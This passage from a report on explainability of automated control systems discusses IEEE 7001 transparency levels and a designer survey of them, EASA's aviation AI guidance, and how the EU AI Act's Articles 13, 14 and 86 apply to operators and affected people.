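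They also concede that some of the higher levels need techniques that developers do not yet have, particularly for systems that learn, but argue that an assessment is still worthwhile if it exposes the gaps. This is a fair defence of using the standard to describe a system. It is less convincing for using the levels as targets, because a company could raise its score by adding an explanation that makes users rely on the system too much.

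### What designers thought of the levels

Schor and colleagues surveyed 40 people who design or build algorithmic systems and interviewed 22 of them. In each interview, they described a system and the level, from 1 to 3, that the standard's examples recommend for it. Four of the 22 found the level appropriate, 11 found it appropriate only under certain conditions, and seven did not find it appropriate.

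One complaint was that the levels are harder to test than they appear. An engineer said he could not give a yes or no answer on whether he had provided "accessible information", because nothing told him who the users were, what they needed to know or how they would best understand it. He also imagined a malicious colleague who complied with the wording by giving whichever true reason for refusing a loan was most likely to offend. Another participant thought that giving rejected applicants a reason without telling them what to do next would only frustrate them.

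The survey also casts doubt on the order of the levels, each of which is meant to be harder to achieve than the last.

| Level | Designers who called it difficult |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6 of 32 (19%) |
| 2 | 16 of 32 (50%) |
| 3 | 11 of 31 (35%) |
| 4 | 12 of 31 (39%) |
| 5 | 26 of 32 (81%) |

Designers called interactive training difficult more often than either kind of immediate explanation. Few had experience with standards, and 18 of the 22 interviewees used none when designing what users see. Only 10 of the 40 people surveyed said they were likely to provide level 3.

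These results are weak evidence about control systems. The interviews were about loan decisions and the moderation of online videos, most participants worked in Europe, and many worked at small companies. The interviews took place in late 2021, before the standard came out, so it is unsurprising that nobody was using it. Schor and colleagues did not test any explanations on users, and they say their study does not assess the standard itself.

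*Physiological data for affective computing in HRI with anthropomorphic service robots* describes a later robot experiment in which one condition was based on IEEE 7001's specifications for non-experts, the public and bystanders. In that condition, the robot gave more and better information, supported by gestures, and there were signs in the room. Because all of these changed together, a comparison with another condition could test their combined effect but not the effect of any one level in the standard.

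Winfield and colleagues hoped that others would write more precise versions of the standard for particular fields, such as automated vehicles. These could deal with the engineer's complaint by naming the users and what they need to know. *Explanations in Autonomous Driving* (2021), a survey of the field, identified no explainability standard for automated driving.

### Explanations in European aviation

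The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) has published concept papers on AI to guide companies that will need its approval. The second issue covers how detailed explanations should be and when they should be given, as well as what they should contain. It separates explanations for end users, such as pilots and air traffic controllers at work, from those for developers, certifiers and investigators, who need them before or after operations.

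For end users, the company has to base the amount of detail on the task, the situation and the user's expertise, and the timing on how urgent the situation is. Users should also be able to ask for more. The two displays that Kent and colleagues propose for their air traffic agent follow much the same division.

Explanations are better divided by task than by audience. Fennedy and colleagues' interviewees wanted explanations much more for writing reports than for live work. A controller who is an end user in the morning may be helping an investigation in the afternoon, so a company that gave controllers only the short display would serve them poorly during the investigation.

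EASA also sorts systems by how much they do:

- Level 1 systems assist a person.
- Level 2 systems cooperate or collaborate with a person.
- Level 3 is "advanced automation", in which the end user may be remote or absent.

EASA's levels describe automation and are unrelated to IEEE's levels of transparency. At EASA's level 3, there may be nobody to read an explanation during the operation, so the record for investigators matters more.

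Earlier issues of EASA's guidance did not cover reinforcement learning, the method behind the optimised advice in the MAHALO experiment. The proposed third issue adds it, along with symbolic AI, which uses explicit rules.

EASA has started to turn its work into regulation. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025) reports that the proposal prepares the industry for level 1 and level 2 systems and covers AI assurance, human factors and ethics. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply this general framework to the rules for each area of aviation. A general framework can require detail that suits the user, but it can't specify that a controller should see the target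 separation, the detail that seemed to matter in the MAHALO results.

The concept paper comes closer than IEEE 7001 to requiring a good explanation, because the company has to relate the explanation's detail and timing to a particular user and task. But a well-argued choice can still fail to help users. In the MAHALO experiment, for example, more detail apparently didn't help. The guidance doesn't set a minimum share of wrong advice that users must catch for an explanation to count as adequate.

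### The EU AI Act

The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024 applies most of its requirements to systems it classes as high-risk. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026), a report by researchers in the field, transparency under the Act includes traceability, explainability, telling people when they are dealing with AI, and not misrepresenting what the AI can do. The report also notes that researchers have no universally accepted definition of transparency or explainability.

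Three articles of the Act set out what different people should receive.

| Article | Recipient | What the recipient should get |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | The deployer, meaning the organisation that uses the system | Instructions on its purpose, accuracy and risks, and on interpreting its output |
| 14 | The people who oversee the system | The means to understand its limits, notice faults, interpret its output, and override or stop it |
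| 86 | A person whom certain decisions affect badly | An explanation of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision |

Article 13 requires a system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The instructions must be concise, complete, correct and clear, which creates the same conflict between completeness and comprehensibility that Beyer and colleagues describe. They must also describe the system's ability to explain its output, but only "where applicable". Read literally, this does not require every system to give a reason for every action.

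The deployer of a controller in a water network would be the water company, not the operator. Another article requires the company to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act therefore largely leaves the company to turn the supplier's instructions into something an operator can use during an alarm.

Article 14 comes closest of these rules to addressing over-reliance. A supplier must design a high-risk system so that people can oversee it effectively, and must provide it in a way that enables those people to stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on its output. Awareness may not be enough, since some of the trained drivers on the Swedish test track still crashed.

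A regulator could still use the word "effectively" in Article 14 to support a stricter test. It could ask a supplier to run simulated shifts with ordinary operators, include some wrong outputs, and report how many the operators caught and how many good outputs they rejected. Article 14 does not prescribe such a trial, and a supplier might instead try to comply by pointing to a training module, a confidence display and a stop button. These would show that operators have help, but not that the help works.

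### Who can ask for an explanation

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to a "clear and meaningful" explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of a system in one of the Act's listed high-risk uses. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects on the person, who must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. A person who is refused a loan could qualify.

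The right to an explanation under Article 86 excludes critical infrastructure, which covers safety components in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. If software that protects a district heating network shut off one street to prevent a burst pipe, a resident whose flat went cold could not use Article 86 to ask why. Winfield and colleagues note that transparency can conflict with security, which may be one argument for the exception. However, a resident could be told that a pipe was at risk without learning anything useful to an attacker.

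The exception matters less for many of the learned controllers that engineers have studied, because the right under Article 86 would seldom have applied to them anyway. Controlling a compressor in a tool factory, for example, is not on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and the controller rarely makes anything like a decision about a particular person. Such a controller could still be high-risk as a safety component of a regulated product that needs an outside safety assessment, but Article 86 does not cover systems that are high-risk for that reason.

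Articles 13 and 14 do not apply directly to cars and aircraft, which come under separate transport laws. The Act instead amends those laws so that the European Commission must take the requirements into account when it writes new rules for AI safety components. In aviation, EASA describes its 2025 proposal as a response to the part of the Act that contains both articles.

Even if the Act had applied directly, Article 13's instructions would not have been addressed to a driver supervising the system in a family car, because the Act does not count someone who uses a system for private purposes as a deployer. Article 86 gives passengers on a driverless shuttle no right to an explanation when it stops, because vehicles are not in the list. What they learn depends on vehicle law and the operator's own choices.

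Nobody can yet observe the effects of Articles 13 and 14, because the duties for high-risk systems have been delayed. They were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and in August 2027 for AI in regulated products. An amendment moved these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). Systems already in use by then generally fall under the duties only if their design changes significantly. A learned controller already in use could therefore come under the duties if retraining its policy counts as such a change.
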